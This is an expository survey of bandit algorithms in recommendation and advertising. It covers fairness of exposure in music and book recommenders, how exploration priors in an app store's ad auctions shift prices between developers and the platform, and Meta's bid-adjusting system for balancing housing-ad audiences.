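Measuring exposure requires knowing which items users saw. Bendada, Salha and Bontempelli (2020), in *Carousel Personalization in Music Streaming Apps with Contextual Bandits*, studied a row of 12 playlists in Deezer's app, only three of which are visible at first. They assume that a user who streams nothing saw just those three, and that a user who streams the sixth saw the first six. They warn that counting every unstreamed playlist as rejected would underestimate its appeal. For example, if 5% of the users who see a playlist stream it, but only 20% swipe far enough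 to see it, the recorded rate would be 1%. The work aimed to increase streams rather than to make exposure more even, and according to *Contributions to Representation Learning with Graph Autoencoders and Applications to Music Recommendation* (2022), it led to live tests and deployment at Deezer.

Infrequent updates can concentrate exposure further. A UCB rule has no random element, so if it updates once a day for a group of users with similar tastes, everyone in the group gets the same 12 of Deezer's 862 candidate playlists until the next day.

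### Items that users did not choose

*Exposure-Aware Recommendation using Contextual Bandits* (Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof, 2022) examines how three linear cascading bandits divide exposure among items. One ranks items by relevance, one by how many topics the list covers, and one by both. The study used ratings from the 1,000 most active users in each of two datasets, Amazon books and MovieLens films. It counted four or five stars as liking an item and randomly split each user's ratings in half. The algorithms used item features from the first half, while the second half determined how likely a simulated user was to click. In each of 50,000 rounds, one random user received a list of 20 items and clicked at most one.

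They weighted each appearance by 1/log₂(1 + k), where k is the position, so the first position counts as 1, the fifth as 0.39 and the twentieth as 0.23. This discount is a convention, and *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes others. The Gini index then measures inequality, from 0 if all items get equal exposure to close to 1 if a few get nearly everything. If 5% of the items shared all the exposure equally, the index would be 0.95.

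With the settings that earned the most clicks, the topic-based bandit showed only 6% of the books across all 50,000 lists. Variety within each list doesn't prevent this, because every user can be shown the same few books covering many topics.

Mansoury and colleagues report that the bandits kept showing some items that users mostly ignored, while rarely showing others that users clicked more often. They conclude that the skew comes from the algorithms rather than the quality of the items. A high rate of ignored impressions is weak evidence for this, because when a list has 20 positions and gets at most one click, at least 95% of impressions must go without a click. The comparison between items is more informative, but it could have other explanations. A book with one click in five impressions may have got that click by chance, or the system may have shown it only to the few people who were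 likely to want it, in which case wider exposure would lower its click rate.

The skew also has no consistent relationship with what users want. On MovieLens, the topic-based bandit had more unequal exposure than the relevance-based one (a Gini index of 0.99 against 0.73) and got more than twice as many clicks. On the Amazon data, its exposure was again more unequal, but it got 31% fewer clicks than the relevance-based one.

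Badly calibrated uncertainty may have contributed. The item features came from different ratings than the simulated clicks, so the linear model could not match the click probabilities exactly. In that case, the confidence ranges can become too narrow, as they do for LinUCB. The researchers did not check whether the ranges contained the true probabilities.

*Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation* (Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof, 2024) varied the multiplier on the exploration bonus from 0.25 to 5 on MovieLens. Exposure became more equal only while the bandit was exploring, and the smallest multiplier gave the best results for both clicks and equality of exposure.

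### Rewarding clicks further down the list

Both papers propose changing the reward. In the 2022 version, a click at position k adds log₂(1 + k) times the item's features to b, instead of adding them once. An item that the user saw and did not click subtracts γ/log₂(1 + k) times its features, with γ set to 0.00005. For a list of five items this gives:

| Position | Ordinary reward for a click | Exposure-aware reward for a click | Penalty if seen and not clicked |
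|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.000050 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.000032 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.000025 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.000022 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.58 | 0.000019 |

If the user clicks the third item, that item receives a reward of 2, the first two receive tiny penalties, and the last two are unaffected. Nearly all the effect comes from the larger rewards, because an item in first position would have to go unclicked 20,000 times for the penalties to cancel the reward from one click there.

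Mansoury and colleagues justify these rewards by arguing that people click the top item partly because it is easy to reach, while a click further down takes effort and shows stronger interest. This may be true of real users, but the paper's simulation can't test it because the simulated click probabilities don't depend on the effort of reaching an item.

If the cascade model is right, the ordinary reward already measures appeal correctly, and the new reward distorts it. Suppose the first item attracts 10% of those who see it and the fifth attracts 5%. The average reward per view is 0.10 for the first and 0.05 × 2.58 = 0.13 for the fifth, so the less appealing item would move up. Each click in the higher position adds a smaller reward, so the item's estimate then falls again. The formula makes items alternate between positions, which evens out exposure but reduces accuracy.

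The 2022 results show modest changes:

| Data and ranking | Change in clicks | Gini index, before and after | Items shown at least once, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, relevance | +1.1% | 0.713, 0.683 | 92%, 93% |
| Amazon, topics | +5.2% | 0.955, 0.955 | 6%, 7% |
| Amazon, both | +4.9% | 0.955, 0.885 | 79%, 81% |
| MovieLens, relevance | +1.7% | 0.731, 0.695 | 94%, 95% |
| MovieLens, topics | −3.9% | 0.988, 0.983 | 57%, 59% |
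| MovieLens, both | −3.6% | 0.972, 0.973 | 35%, 42% |

The 2024 experiments used only the relevance-based bandit, on MovieLens and Yahoo music ratings. They compared several reward formulas with two other remedies: partly shuffling each list, and a version of the merit-based method described below. The table gives the MovieLens results for lists of ten. The equality scores are 1 minus the Gini index, so higher means more equal.

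| Method | Clicks per list | Equality, counting appearances | Equality, weighted by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit | 0.372 | 0.397 | 0.366 |
| Partly shuffled lists | 0.372 | 0.397 | 0.385 |
| Merit-based exposure | 0.357 | 0.403 | 0.416 |
| Exposure-aware, logarithmic | 0.361 | 0.494 | 0.514 |
| Exposure-aware, exponential | 0.372 | 0.407 | 0.434 |

The logarithmic reward made exposure much more equal but reduced clicks by 3%. The Yahoo results were similar. Shuffling didn't reduce clicks, as the cascade model predicts, but it can't give exposure to items that never make the list.

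The exponential reward raises doubts about why the method works. It multiplies a click at position k by 0.9 to the power k − 1, so a click in tenth position earns only 0.39. This reverses the stated principle, yet exposure became more equal. Mansoury and colleagues set the penalty to zero in this comparison, so the gains did not come from penalizing ignored items. Their theoretical bound on regret doesn't cover the logarithmic reward, because it requires every weight to be at most 1, and log₂(1 + k) exceeds 1 from the second position on.

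### Why a near-tie can give one item almost everything

A bandit that estimates every click rate correctly can still produce very unequal exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Bai et al., 2021) gives the example of a website that promotes new albums on its front page. A bandit that maximises clicks learns which album has the highest click rate and keeps showing it, even if other albums' rates are almost as high.

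How quickly this happens depends on the algorithm. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, derive a long-run formula for how UCB rules divide impressions between two options. Applied to UCB1 and two albums with click rates of 3.0% and 2.9%, it gives the following:

| Total impressions | Share of the 2.9% album |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 43% |
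| 100 million | 13% |
| 1 billion | 3% |
| 10 billion | 0.4% |

UCB1 concentrates exposure slowly because its exploration bonus is so large, and rules with smaller bonuses would probably do so much sooner. The second album ends up with almost no exposure, although it has 97% of the first one's appeal.

Thompson sampling can give two equally good items unequal exposure. In 20,000 simulated runs of 10,000 rounds each, Kalvit and Zeevi found that UCB1 split the rounds roughly evenly between two identical options, while Thompson sampling gave one of them anything from almost none to almost all of the rounds. Neither option has an advantage on average, but an album that is launched only once could still get almost no exposure. The imbalance was milder when rewards were rare, so it may be smaller for clicks than for more frequent responses.

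### Exposure in proportion to merit

To prevent such outcomes, Wang and colleagues require that exposure be proportional to merit. The platform chooses a function f that turns an item's average reward μ into a positive merit score. For any two items a and b, the probabilities π of showing them must satisfy

π(a) / f(μₐ) = π(b) / f(μ_b).

Only one policy meets this condition. It gives each item a share of exposure equal to the item's merit divided by the total merit of all items. If merit is the click rate, the two albums get 51% and 49% of the exposure.

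Fairness regret measures how far a system departs from this policy by adding up, in each round, the absolute differences between the items' fair probabilities and the system's. Always showing the first album gives a fairness regret of 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 per round. Reward regret compares the system with the fair policy rather than with the best item, so it is negative when an unfair system earns more reward than the fair policy.

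The system has to estimate the true rates. The Thompson sampling version draws plausible rates from the posterior, then picks an item at random using the probabilities that would be fair if those rates were true. The UCB version uses the most favourable rates within its confidence ranges. Wang and colleagues prove that both kinds of regret grow roughly in proportion to √T.

The researchers tested the method on a data set with 14 overlapping classes, treating each class as an item. After two million rounds, ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling gave almost all exposure to one item, although another had only slightly lower merit. The fair versions converged to the fair shares. Results on the Yahoo news log were less clear because articles' click rates changed over time. With linear models, fairness regret also kept growing on the class data, which they attribute to misspecification.

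### What guaranteed exposure costs users

One objection to guaranteed exposure is that it makes users look at poor items so that the makers of those items get a share. How much users lose depends on how steeply merit rises with the click rate. The table compares three merit functions when the best item has a click rate of 3%.

| Merit function | Share of a 2.9% item | Share of a 1% item | Clicks lost by including the 1% item |
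|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 49% | 25% | 17% |
| exp(10μ) | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| exp(200μ) | 45% | 2% | 1% |

The steepest function treats the nearly tied items almost equally and rarely shows the poor item. But steep functions are harder to learn, because a small error in the estimated click rate causes a large error in exposure. With exp(200μ), overestimating a click rate by one percentage point multiplies the item's merit by 7.4. The limit Wang and colleagues prove for fairness regret therefore grows with the steepness.

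Large catalogues are a more serious problem. If ten items have a 3% click rate and 1,000 have a 1% click rate, setting merit equal to the click rate gives 97% of impressions to the 1% items, and users click 65% less often than if they saw only the 3% items. Even setting merit to exp(200μ), where μ is the click rate, loses 43% of clicks. A platform could limit the guarantee to items that pass a relevance test, as Spotify does with its exploration, but items that fail the test would then get no exposure. It could also calculate merit separately for each user, as the linear version of the method does, so that jazz listeners mostly see jazz.

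A common reason for accepting some loss to make exposure fairer is that creators who get no exposure will leave. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which studies platforms that match users with one another, calls merit-based fairness at best a heuristic proxy for retention. Such fairness keeps people on the platform only if the exposure they deserve by merit happens to be the amount they need to stay.

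Some fairness rules add less regret but offer weaker guarantees. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) requires preferential treatment to follow the order of merit for every type of user and in every round, and adds little regret. Fairness by order alone can still let one item receive all the exposure, as Wang and colleagues point out about earlier work of this kind. The 2026 paper also finds that a small amount of manipulated feedback can persistently distort exposure without noticeably changing how regret grows. A platform that monitors only its lost clicks could therefore miss the manipulation.

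Proportional exposure may also be impossible in a list. A song that deserves 60% of the exposure in a five-song list would have to fill three positions. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) notes this problem for systems that choose several options at once. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) handles lists of varying length by comparing each item's share of the available positions with its share of the merit.

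### Fairness between and within groups of items

Giving each item exposure based on its merit can still leave a small group of items with little exposure in total. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (Pokhriyal, Jain and colleagues, 2024) combines a minimum share for each group with merit-based exposure inside it. If any group has fallen below its minimum, the algorithm picks the group furthest below. Otherwise it picks the group with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. It then chooses an item within that group in proportion to merit.

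In the main simulation, a majority group had 50 items with average rewards between 0.7 and 1, and a minority group had 10 items with average rewards between 0.5 and 0.8. Each group was guaranteed 40% of the rounds. Merit-based exposure without group guarantees would give the minority about 13% of the rounds, mostly because it has fewer items. Group guarantees without merit-based exposure would favour the best item in each group.

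Pokhriyal and colleagues' settings imply that, in the long run, the fair policy earns about 0.78 per round on average, while the best single item earns about 0.99. The guarantees and the merit rule together therefore reduce the reward by about a fifth. This is a substantial loss compared with ordinary UCB, though the paper describes it as not significant.

### Which cause each remedy corrects

An item can get little exposure because few people like it, because the system wrongly feels sure that few people like it, or because the system ignores position and counts unseen impressions as rejections. The remedies differ in what they do about each:

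| Remedy | Users like the item less | The system is overconfident about a good item | The system counts unseen impressions as rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade updates | no change | no correction | corrects the estimate if the cascade model holds |
| Wider confidence ranges | more exposure for a while | helps if the ranges were too narrow | little help |
| Exposure-aware reward | raises exposure if the item gets clicks low in the list | helps only if the item still appears | offsets some of the error without measuring it |
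| Merit-based exposure | gives a share that matches its merit | keeps showing the item, so the estimate can recover | no correction, because estimated merit stays too low |
| Minimum share for a group | raises the group's exposure | helps if the item gets some of that share | no correction |

Merit-based exposure can help correct overconfident estimates because it keeps showing items whose click rates the system underestimates. Suppose two items both have a true click rate of 3%, but the system estimates one of them at 1%. A greedy rule would never show that item again. If exposure is proportional to estimated click rate, the item still gets a quarter of the impressions, and 1,000 of those would bring about 30 clicks instead of the predicted 10.

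Apart from Deezer's work on streams, the evidence for these remedies comes from simulations and old logs. Users' simulated tastes stay fixed, no new items arrive, and no creator quits, so the experiments can't show whether fairer exposure keeps creators or satisfies users in the long run. Google's live test of reserved positions for new and little-watched videos is the closest evidence from a real platform, but it measured how many videos found an audience, not how evenly exposure was spread.

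A platform can find out which cause applies by showing a neglected item in first position to 1,000 randomly chosen users. If its click rate there is as low as the system predicted, the low exposure reflects real preferences, and giving the item more exposure is a choice about fairness that makes the list less relevant to users. If the rate is much higher, the estimate was wrong, and the old logs can help show why. A click rate that was low only in the lower positions suggests that many users never saw the item, while a few unlucky impressions at the top suggest that the system was overconfident.

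## How an app store's assumptions about new ads change prices and allocation

In the systems described so far, a wrong estimate changes which items people see. In an ad auction, it also changes what advertisers pay, because the platform's estimate for the losing ad helps set the winner's price. A platform that overrates new ads can therefore earn more from established ones.

*Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2025) estimates the size of this effect with data from the leading Android app store in a large Asian country. The store has about 100 million users. When someone searches for a keyword such as "games", it shows one sponsored app above the ordinary results. The developer pays only if the user installs the app.

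### How the auction sets the price

Each auction has four steps:

1. Every competing developer submits a bid b, the most they will pay for an install.
2. The store gives each app a quality score q, its estimate of the probability that a user who sees the ad will install the app.
3. The store shows the app with the highest b × q, if that product exceeds a minimum called the reserve price.
4. If the user installs the app, the developer pays the lowest bid that would still have won. When app 1 wins and app 2 comes second,

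payment per install = b₂q₂ / q₁.

If the reserve price is higher than b₂q₂, it takes the place of b₂q₂ in the formula.

The store keeps a separate Beta posterior for each app on each keyword and uses Thompson sampling to draw a new q from it for every auction. An app that is new to a keyword starts at Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 10%, even if it has a long record on other keywords.

A developer's own bid affects whether the app wins but doesn't appear in the payment formula. In a single auction, the best strategy is therefore to bid exactly what an install is worth to the developer, because bidding less risks losing a profitable install and bidding more risks paying more than the install is worth.

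Suppose an established app, the incumbent, bids $1 and has a long record showing an install rate of 1%. A new app, the entrant, also bids $1, but its true install rate is 0.13%, the median for new ads in the study. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 impressions if the entrant's draw were the same each time and the reserve price had no effect.

| Entrant's draw | Winner | Payment per install | Installs | Store's revenue | Value of installs to the developer |
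|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | incumbent | $0.20 | 10 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 0.8% | incumbent | $0.80 | 10 | $8.00 | $10.00 |
| 2% | entrant | $0.50 | 1.3 | $0.65 | $1.30 |

When the draw rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, users still see the same ad, but the incumbent pays four times as much. No value is lost, and $6 moves from the developer to the store. Once the draw exceeds 1%, the entrant wins and most of the value disappears. Revenue also falls, because few users install the entrant's app and the formula divides by the entrant's inflated score, which lowers its price. The store earns the most when the entrant's score is just below the incumbent's.

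### Why the price stays high

A new app's first draws are usually far above 1%, so it mostly wins at first. The next table compares the store's prior with Beta(1,499), which has a mean of 0.2%, as the app collects impressions without an install.

| Prior and record of the entrant | Average score | Chance that it beats the incumbent | Incumbent's average payment per install when it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
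| Beta(1,9), no impressions | 10% | 91% | $0.49 |
| Beta(1,9), 100 impressions | 0.9% | 33% | $0.41 |
| Beta(1,9), 300 impressions | 0.3% | 4% | $0.28 |
| Beta(1,9), 1,000 impressions | 0.1% | almost 0 | $0.10 |
| Beta(1,499), no impressions | 0.2% | 0.7% | $0.19 |

The store learns about an app only when that app wins. After 300 impressions, the entrant wins about one auction in 22, so its score hardly changes, while its draws continue to set the incumbent's price in the other 21. Because the overrated app keeps coming second, the store gets little data to correct its overestimate. The same lack of data keeps underrated items from being shown in the feedback loop described earlier.

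The median keyword in the study had 1,434 auctions in a week. If only these two apps competed and the entrant got no installs (a 70% chance at its true rate), the entrant would win about 260 of those auctions under Beta(1,9) and about 9 under Beta(1,499). The store would earn about $4.00 from the incumbent under Beta(1,9), compared with $2.70 under Beta(1,499), even though the incumbent would get 12 installs instead of 14.

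### Revenue against efficiency

Real keywords have many more bidders, with a median of 37 in the week studied, of which about 20 were new. Rashid and colleagues had an unusually complete record of these auctions, including the bids and scores of the losers. They used it in three stages:

1. They estimated each app's install rate on each keyword from six months of impressions.
2. They took each developer's average bid as the true value of an install.
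3. They re-ran one week of auctions, covering 5.18 million impressions on 1,800 keywords, with different priors for new apps. They kept the competitors, values and install rates the same.

They judged each prior by revenue and by efficiency, which is the total value of the installs to developers before any payment. Efficiency was highest with a prior mean of 0.002 (0.2%). The median install rate of new ads was 0.0013 and the mean was 0.0035, so this prior mean is slightly higher than the install rate of a typical new ad. Revenue was highest with a prior mean of 0.1 (10%), where it was about 32% higher than at 0.002 and efficiency was about 5% lower.

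The prior mean of 0.1 was the most profitable one tested in the main analysis. It was also the highest, and revenue was still rising there, so a higher prior mean might be more profitable.

Calibration explains part of the contrast. The most profitable prior, Beta(1,9), is badly miscalibrated. Its central 90% runs from about 0.6% to 28%, but more than half of the new ads had install rates below 0.6%. The most efficient prior, Beta(1,499), roughly matches the new ads. Its median is 0.14%, almost exactly the median of the new ads.

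Most of the extra revenue came from auctions in which a new app finished second. Revenue from auctions won by new apps fell, but by a smaller amount. In the study's scaled currency units, the total value of installs fell from about 3.8 million to 3.6 million, while the store's revenue rose from about 0.9 million to 1.2 million. Developers were therefore left with about 2.4 million instead of 2.9 million, a loss of about a sixth. Users probably also saw less relevant ads, but the total value of installs doesn't include any loss to them.

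The effect depends on how strong the competition already is. Rashid and colleagues call a keyword "thick" if the second-highest score is usually close to the highest, and "thin" if it is usually far below. A high prior increased revenue most on thin keywords, where an overrated entrant can raise the price a lot without overtaking the incumbent.

### What the simulations leave open

These counterfactual results come from a structural model, which simulates outcomes using assumptions about why developers bid as they do. The store was already using Beta(1,9) and never ran the alternative priors. In the simulation, switching to the more efficient prior would have cut the store's revenue on these keywords by about 24%.

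Rashid and colleagues describe the high prior as the store's way of handling the cold start, since it gives new apps a chance to win and be judged. There is a case for some exploration of this kind, because new apps had a higher average install rate than established ones on 12% of keywords. The paper does not show that the store chose its prior to raise prices. The store could have picked Beta(1,9) as a round, generous guess and never measured its effect on prices.

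The greatest threat to the revenue estimate is that developers might respond to the prior. A patient incumbent could deliberately lose some auctions so that the store learns how poor the entrant is, then win again at a lower price. Rashid and colleagues tested for this in several ways:

- Incumbents did not lower their bids after a new app's high score raised their costs.
- In a model that allows for planning ahead, 93.6% of the incumbents studied behaved as if they cared only about the current auction.
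- Losing once to a new app lowered the price that the incumbent could expect in the next auction by only about 2.7%, and another new app arrived about every 70 auctions.
- When they assumed that every incumbent was fully patient, revenue still rose with the prior. At the highest prior tested, which was above 0.1, it was about 9% lower than in the main model.

They also gave each developer a daily spending limit equal to the most the developer had spent on that keyword in any one day. Revenue was lower, but it still rose with the prior. Letting the value of an install vary from auction to auction changed revenue by less than 2%.

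Other assumptions got less scrutiny. A fifth of new ads had fewer than 100 impressions in six months, and an ad with a true install rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of getting no installs in 100 impressions. The simulation would treat an ad with no installs as worthless, which makes exploration look less valuable than it is. The one-week horizon has the same effect, since the benefit of finding a good app lasts as long as people search for the keyword. The truly efficient prior may therefore be higher than 0.002, though these problems are unlikely to account for a fiftyfold difference.

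The tests also lowered the prior mean and increased confidence in it at the same time. Rashid and colleagues kept the first Beta parameter at 1, so Beta(1,9) carries the weight of 10 impressions and Beta(1,499) the weight of 500. We therefore can't tell from the results what a low prior mean with wide uncertainty would do, although a calibrated system might use such a prior when apps vary widely.

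The 1,800 keywords bring in only about 19% of the store's search-ad revenue. Rashid and colleagues left out searches for a particular app by name, which they describe as naturally thin. The price effect could be stronger for those searches.

### What UCB adds

Rashid and colleagues ran the same auctions with a UCB rule. It gives an app with I impressions and C installs, after t auctions on the keyword, the score

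q = C/(I + 1) + ρ√(ln(t + 1)/(I + 1)),

where ρ sets the amount of exploration. With ρ = 0.04, new apps received 18% of impressions, the same share as under Thompson sampling with the store's prior. Revenue was about 25% higher than under Thompson sampling, and efficiency was slightly higher too.

This happens because UCB always adds a bonus for uncertainty to a losing app's score. Suppose a keyword has had 100,000 auctions and the incumbent, with its 1% install rate, has won nearly all of them. An entrant that bids the same has had 300 impressions and no installs. Under UCB, the entrant's score is about 0.78% and the incumbent's is 1.04%, so the incumbent pays $0.75 per install. Under Thompson sampling, the incumbent would pay an average of $0.28. As more auctions run, the entrant's UCB bonus rises slightly until the entrant wins again. In the simulations, the scores of losing apps stayed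 too high throughout the week under UCB, while under Thompson sampling the error shrank towards zero.

Twitter's engineers corrected their inflated UCB scores by multiplying them all by the same constant. That wouldn't help here, because the payment depends on the ratio of two scores, so the constant cancels out.

In the app store simulations, more exploration raised revenue within a week, so a platform that judges exploration by revenue alone could explore too much without noticing. Companies often regard exploration as a short-term expense instead. *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (Soboleva and Pudovikov, 2025) presents a similar rule for pay-per-click auctions, developed in part at Avito, and includes a mechanism to protect short-term profits during exploration.

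### A separate prior for each keyword

One prior cannot suit every keyword, because average install rates in the data ranged from 0.02% to 49%. A prior mean of 10% is far too high for most keywords and too low for a few. Rashid and colleagues therefore simulated a separate prior for each keyword, chosen to maximise a weighted sum of revenue and efficiency. They varied the weights to find the best available combinations of the two.

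Keyword-specific priors improved on a shared prior in thin, medium and thick markets. On thick keywords, they raised revenue by about 5% over the most profitable shared prior. On thin keywords, the store could nearly triple its revenue while losing less than 1% of efficiency, probably because a dominant incumbent keeps winning even when the runner-up's score rises sharply. Rashid and colleagues chose and evaluated each prior on the same simulated week, so a platform that had to choose in advance would probably gain less.

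Whether this is a remedy depends on how much weight the platform gives to efficiency and to revenue. If it cares only about efficiency, keyword-specific priors send impressions to the apps that users are most likely to install and developers value most. If it cares mainly about revenue, it can use the same priors to find keywords where it can charge incumbents more with little risk of showing the wrong ad. Tripling revenue with almost no change in total value means nearly all the extra money comes from developers.

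### Priors estimated from earlier ads

A platform could instead set the prior from the record of earlier ads, without considering revenue. *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking* (Han, Moparthi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method at the gaming platform Roblox. One advertised game can have many creatives (combinations of image, title and video), most with very little data. The method uses a hierarchy that runs from the platform average down through the audience segment, the game and the campaign to the creative. Each level supplies the prior mean for the level below it.

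For an ad with n impressions and y successes, the estimate is

(κμ + y) / (κ + n), with κ = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1.

Here μ is the prior mean and σ² is the variance of the true rates of ads at the same level. The number κ is the weight of the prior, measured in impressions. If similar ads have very different true rates, σ² is large and an ad's own record soon outweighs the prior.

The observed rates of past ads vary more than their true rates, because small samples add random variation. Han and colleagues calculate how much variation chance alone would produce and subtract it from the observed variation to get σ². They can then compute the prior strengths from old logs instead of tuning them by hand.

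For the app store, μ might be 0.35%, the mean rate of its new ads. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 0.5% (an invented figure), κ would be about 139. A new app would start with an average score of 0.35% instead of 10%. After 139 impressions and one install, its observed rate would be 0.72% and its estimate about 0.54%, halfway between the observed rate and the prior mean. A hierarchy could also use the app's record on other keywords, which the store's prior does not include.

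Han and colleagues tested the method by replaying Roblox traffic. The method draws a score for each creative from that creative's posterior, then passes a shortlist to a ranking model that needs more compute. For each shortlist, they measured the highest play rate (the probability that a user enters the advertised game) that the ranking model predicted for any creative.

| Creatives passed on | Predicted play rate, compared with one random creative per campaign |
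|---|---|
| Random shortlist | +2.80% |
| Shortlist by Thompson sampling | +8.14% |
| Shortlist by highest average estimate | +9.51% |
| All creatives | +18.36% |

The three shortlists were the same size, so the gain over the random one comes from the estimates. Exploration appears to reduce performance by 1.37 percentage points, but the replay is another offline test, so its results include this loss but not the benefit of what the system learns. Roblox put the method into production after a live A/B test, for which Han and colleagues give no figures.

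They did not test whether the posterior ranges contain the true rates, and one shortcut could make the ranges too narrow. The system counts impressions separately for each attribute, such as country or device, and uses the smallest count as the amount of evidence for a combination of attributes. A creative with 100 impressions in Brazil and 100 on phones may have had only 20 on phones in Brazil, but the system uses 100 for that combination.

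The Roblox method sets no auction prices, so it doesn't show how estimated priors would affect revenue. Its design does suggest a way to weaken the link between priors and prices. The random draw decides only which creatives reach the ranking model, so an optimistic draw can get a creative considered without directly raising a rival's price.

Calibrated scores wouldn't remove the platform's influence over prices either. *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (2021) studies a platform that knows the true click rates but can choose how closely its scores reflect them, as long as the scores are right on average. Suppose two ads both bid $1 per click, and each is equally likely to have a click rate of 1% or 3%, independently of the other. If the platform ranks them by their true rates, it earns an average of $15 per 1,000 impressions, and the clicks are worth $25 to the advertisers. If it scores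 both at 2%, which is correct on average, the winner always pays its full bid. The platform then earns $20, but the clicks are worth only $20. The less accurate scores increase its revenue even though they are still calibrated.

### Disclosure

Rashid and colleagues write that regulators could view a prior far above real install rates as an "abuse of the learning process". Developers bid their true values because they expect to pay the second price. If the platform's prior keeps pushing the runner-up's score close to the winner's, winning developers pay nearly their full bids, as in a first-price auction. They would have bid less in an auction with those rules. Rashid and colleagues suggest that regulators could require some disclosure, but leave open what platforms should reveal. They expect platforms to object that bidders would use the information to manipulate the auction.

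In *United States v. Google LLC*, US district judge Mehta (2025) ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its search ad auctions, so that it cannot raise prices by "secretly fine-tuning" them. The judgment lasts six years, and a technical committee will help enforce it. Mehta did not require Google to give advertisers detailed data on individual searches.

The order came from an antitrust case and was not aimed specifically at exploration. A large increase in the starting scores of new ads might count as a material change, but a rule about changes would not cover a prior that had been too high from the start. The app store used the same prior for every new ad in the data. To reveal the problem, it would have had to publish the average score it gave new ads, 10%, and the average install rate they later achieved, 0.35%.

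## Meta's correction of who sees housing ads

While a housing ad runs on Facebook or Instagram, Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who have seen the ad with the people the advertiser targeted, and adjusts the ad's bids to make the two groups more similar in sex and race. The system is not an exploration bandit, because it doesn't show ads to learn how people respond to them. Unlike merit-based exposure, which divides impressions among items, it divides one ad's impressions among groups of people, using uncertain demographic estimates in a live auction.

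### How neutral targeting leads to skewed delivery

A landlord can target everyone within 15 miles of a building and still reach mostly one sex or race. Meta's white paper on the system, *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), lists competition between advertisers and differences in how groups engage with ads, two of the causes that Corpus and Koenecke give. It adds that a model may underestimate a group's interest if its training data aren't diverse enough. Slow learning, which Lambrecht and Tucker proposed as a cause in searches on rare names, could also contribute.

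Small differences in prediction can have large effects, because the ad with the highest total value wins the auction:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose a housing ad bids $10 per click and has a predicted click rate of 2.1% for men and 1.9% for women. Leaving quality scores aside, the ad is worth $0.21 per impression for men and $0.19 for women. If the best competing ad is worth $0.20 for everyone, the housing ad wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. If women's true click rate is also 2.1%, the feedback loop keeps the estimate for women too low, because women never see the ad and the system gets no data from them to correct it.

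### The settlement with the Justice Department

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its housing ads discriminated in violation of the Fair Housing Act, and the two sides settled at once. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, give up a tool that found audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and build a system that reduces "variance" by sex and estimated race.

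Variance here is not the statistical quantity. It is the share of an ad's impressions that would have to go to other groups for the actual audience to match the eligible one:

variance = ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between delivered and eligible shares).

For example, an ad might have these shares:

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 10% | 5 |
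| Hispanic | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| White | 55% | 65% | 10 |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The differences add up to 20 points, and the variance is half that, or 10%. If the ad had 10,000 impressions, moving 1,000 of them from white users to Black and Hispanic users would bring the variance to zero.

In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) set out how many housing ads had to stay within a given variance. The targets rose in stages until the end of 2023, when they reached these levels:

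| Highest variance allowed | Ads with over 1,000 impressions | Ads with at least 300 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for sex | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| 5% for sex | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| 10% for race | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| 5% for race | 61.0% | 56.8% |

### How the system adjusts bids

The technical account comes from Meta's own engineers, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. The system works in a loop:

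1. Estimate each group's eligible share from the ads that the targeted users have recently seen.
2. Let the housing ad collect a batch of k impressions, then count its viewers by sex and estimated race. Sex comes from users' profiles. Race comes from a standard method that combines a person's surname and zip code with US census statistics.
3. Add random noise to the counts, so that they don't reveal any individual's sex or race.
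4. Compare the delivered shares with the eligible ones, and note which groups have had too few impressions.
5. When the ad next enters an auction, give a neural network this information and a numerical summary of the user's past behaviour. The network decides whether to raise the bid.
6. Multiply the bid accordingly, run the auction, and measure again after another k impressions.

In the earlier example, raising the bid by 10% for women would lift the ad's value from $0.19 to $0.209, enough to win.

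The network learns its policy in a simulator that replays old auctions with random bid changes. Its reward is the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved ones. If women are underserved and a batch of 15 impressions reaches nine women and six men, the reward is 3, plus or minus the noise. The network receives only this total, and learns to assign each impression a value so that the values add up to it.

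Meta emphasises that the network never receives an individual's sex or race. But the average reward for an impression is the probability that the viewer belongs to an underserved group minus the probability that they don't, so maximising it means guessing people's group from their behaviour. If someone's summary suggests a 70% chance that they are a woman, and women are underserved, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the network raises the bid.

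The system uses separate networks for sex and race, and raises the bid only if both select an increase. A second version also lowers the bid in every other case. Both changes are fixed in size. In past auctions, the increase would have moved a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time, and the decrease would have moved it to the bottom about 85% of the time.

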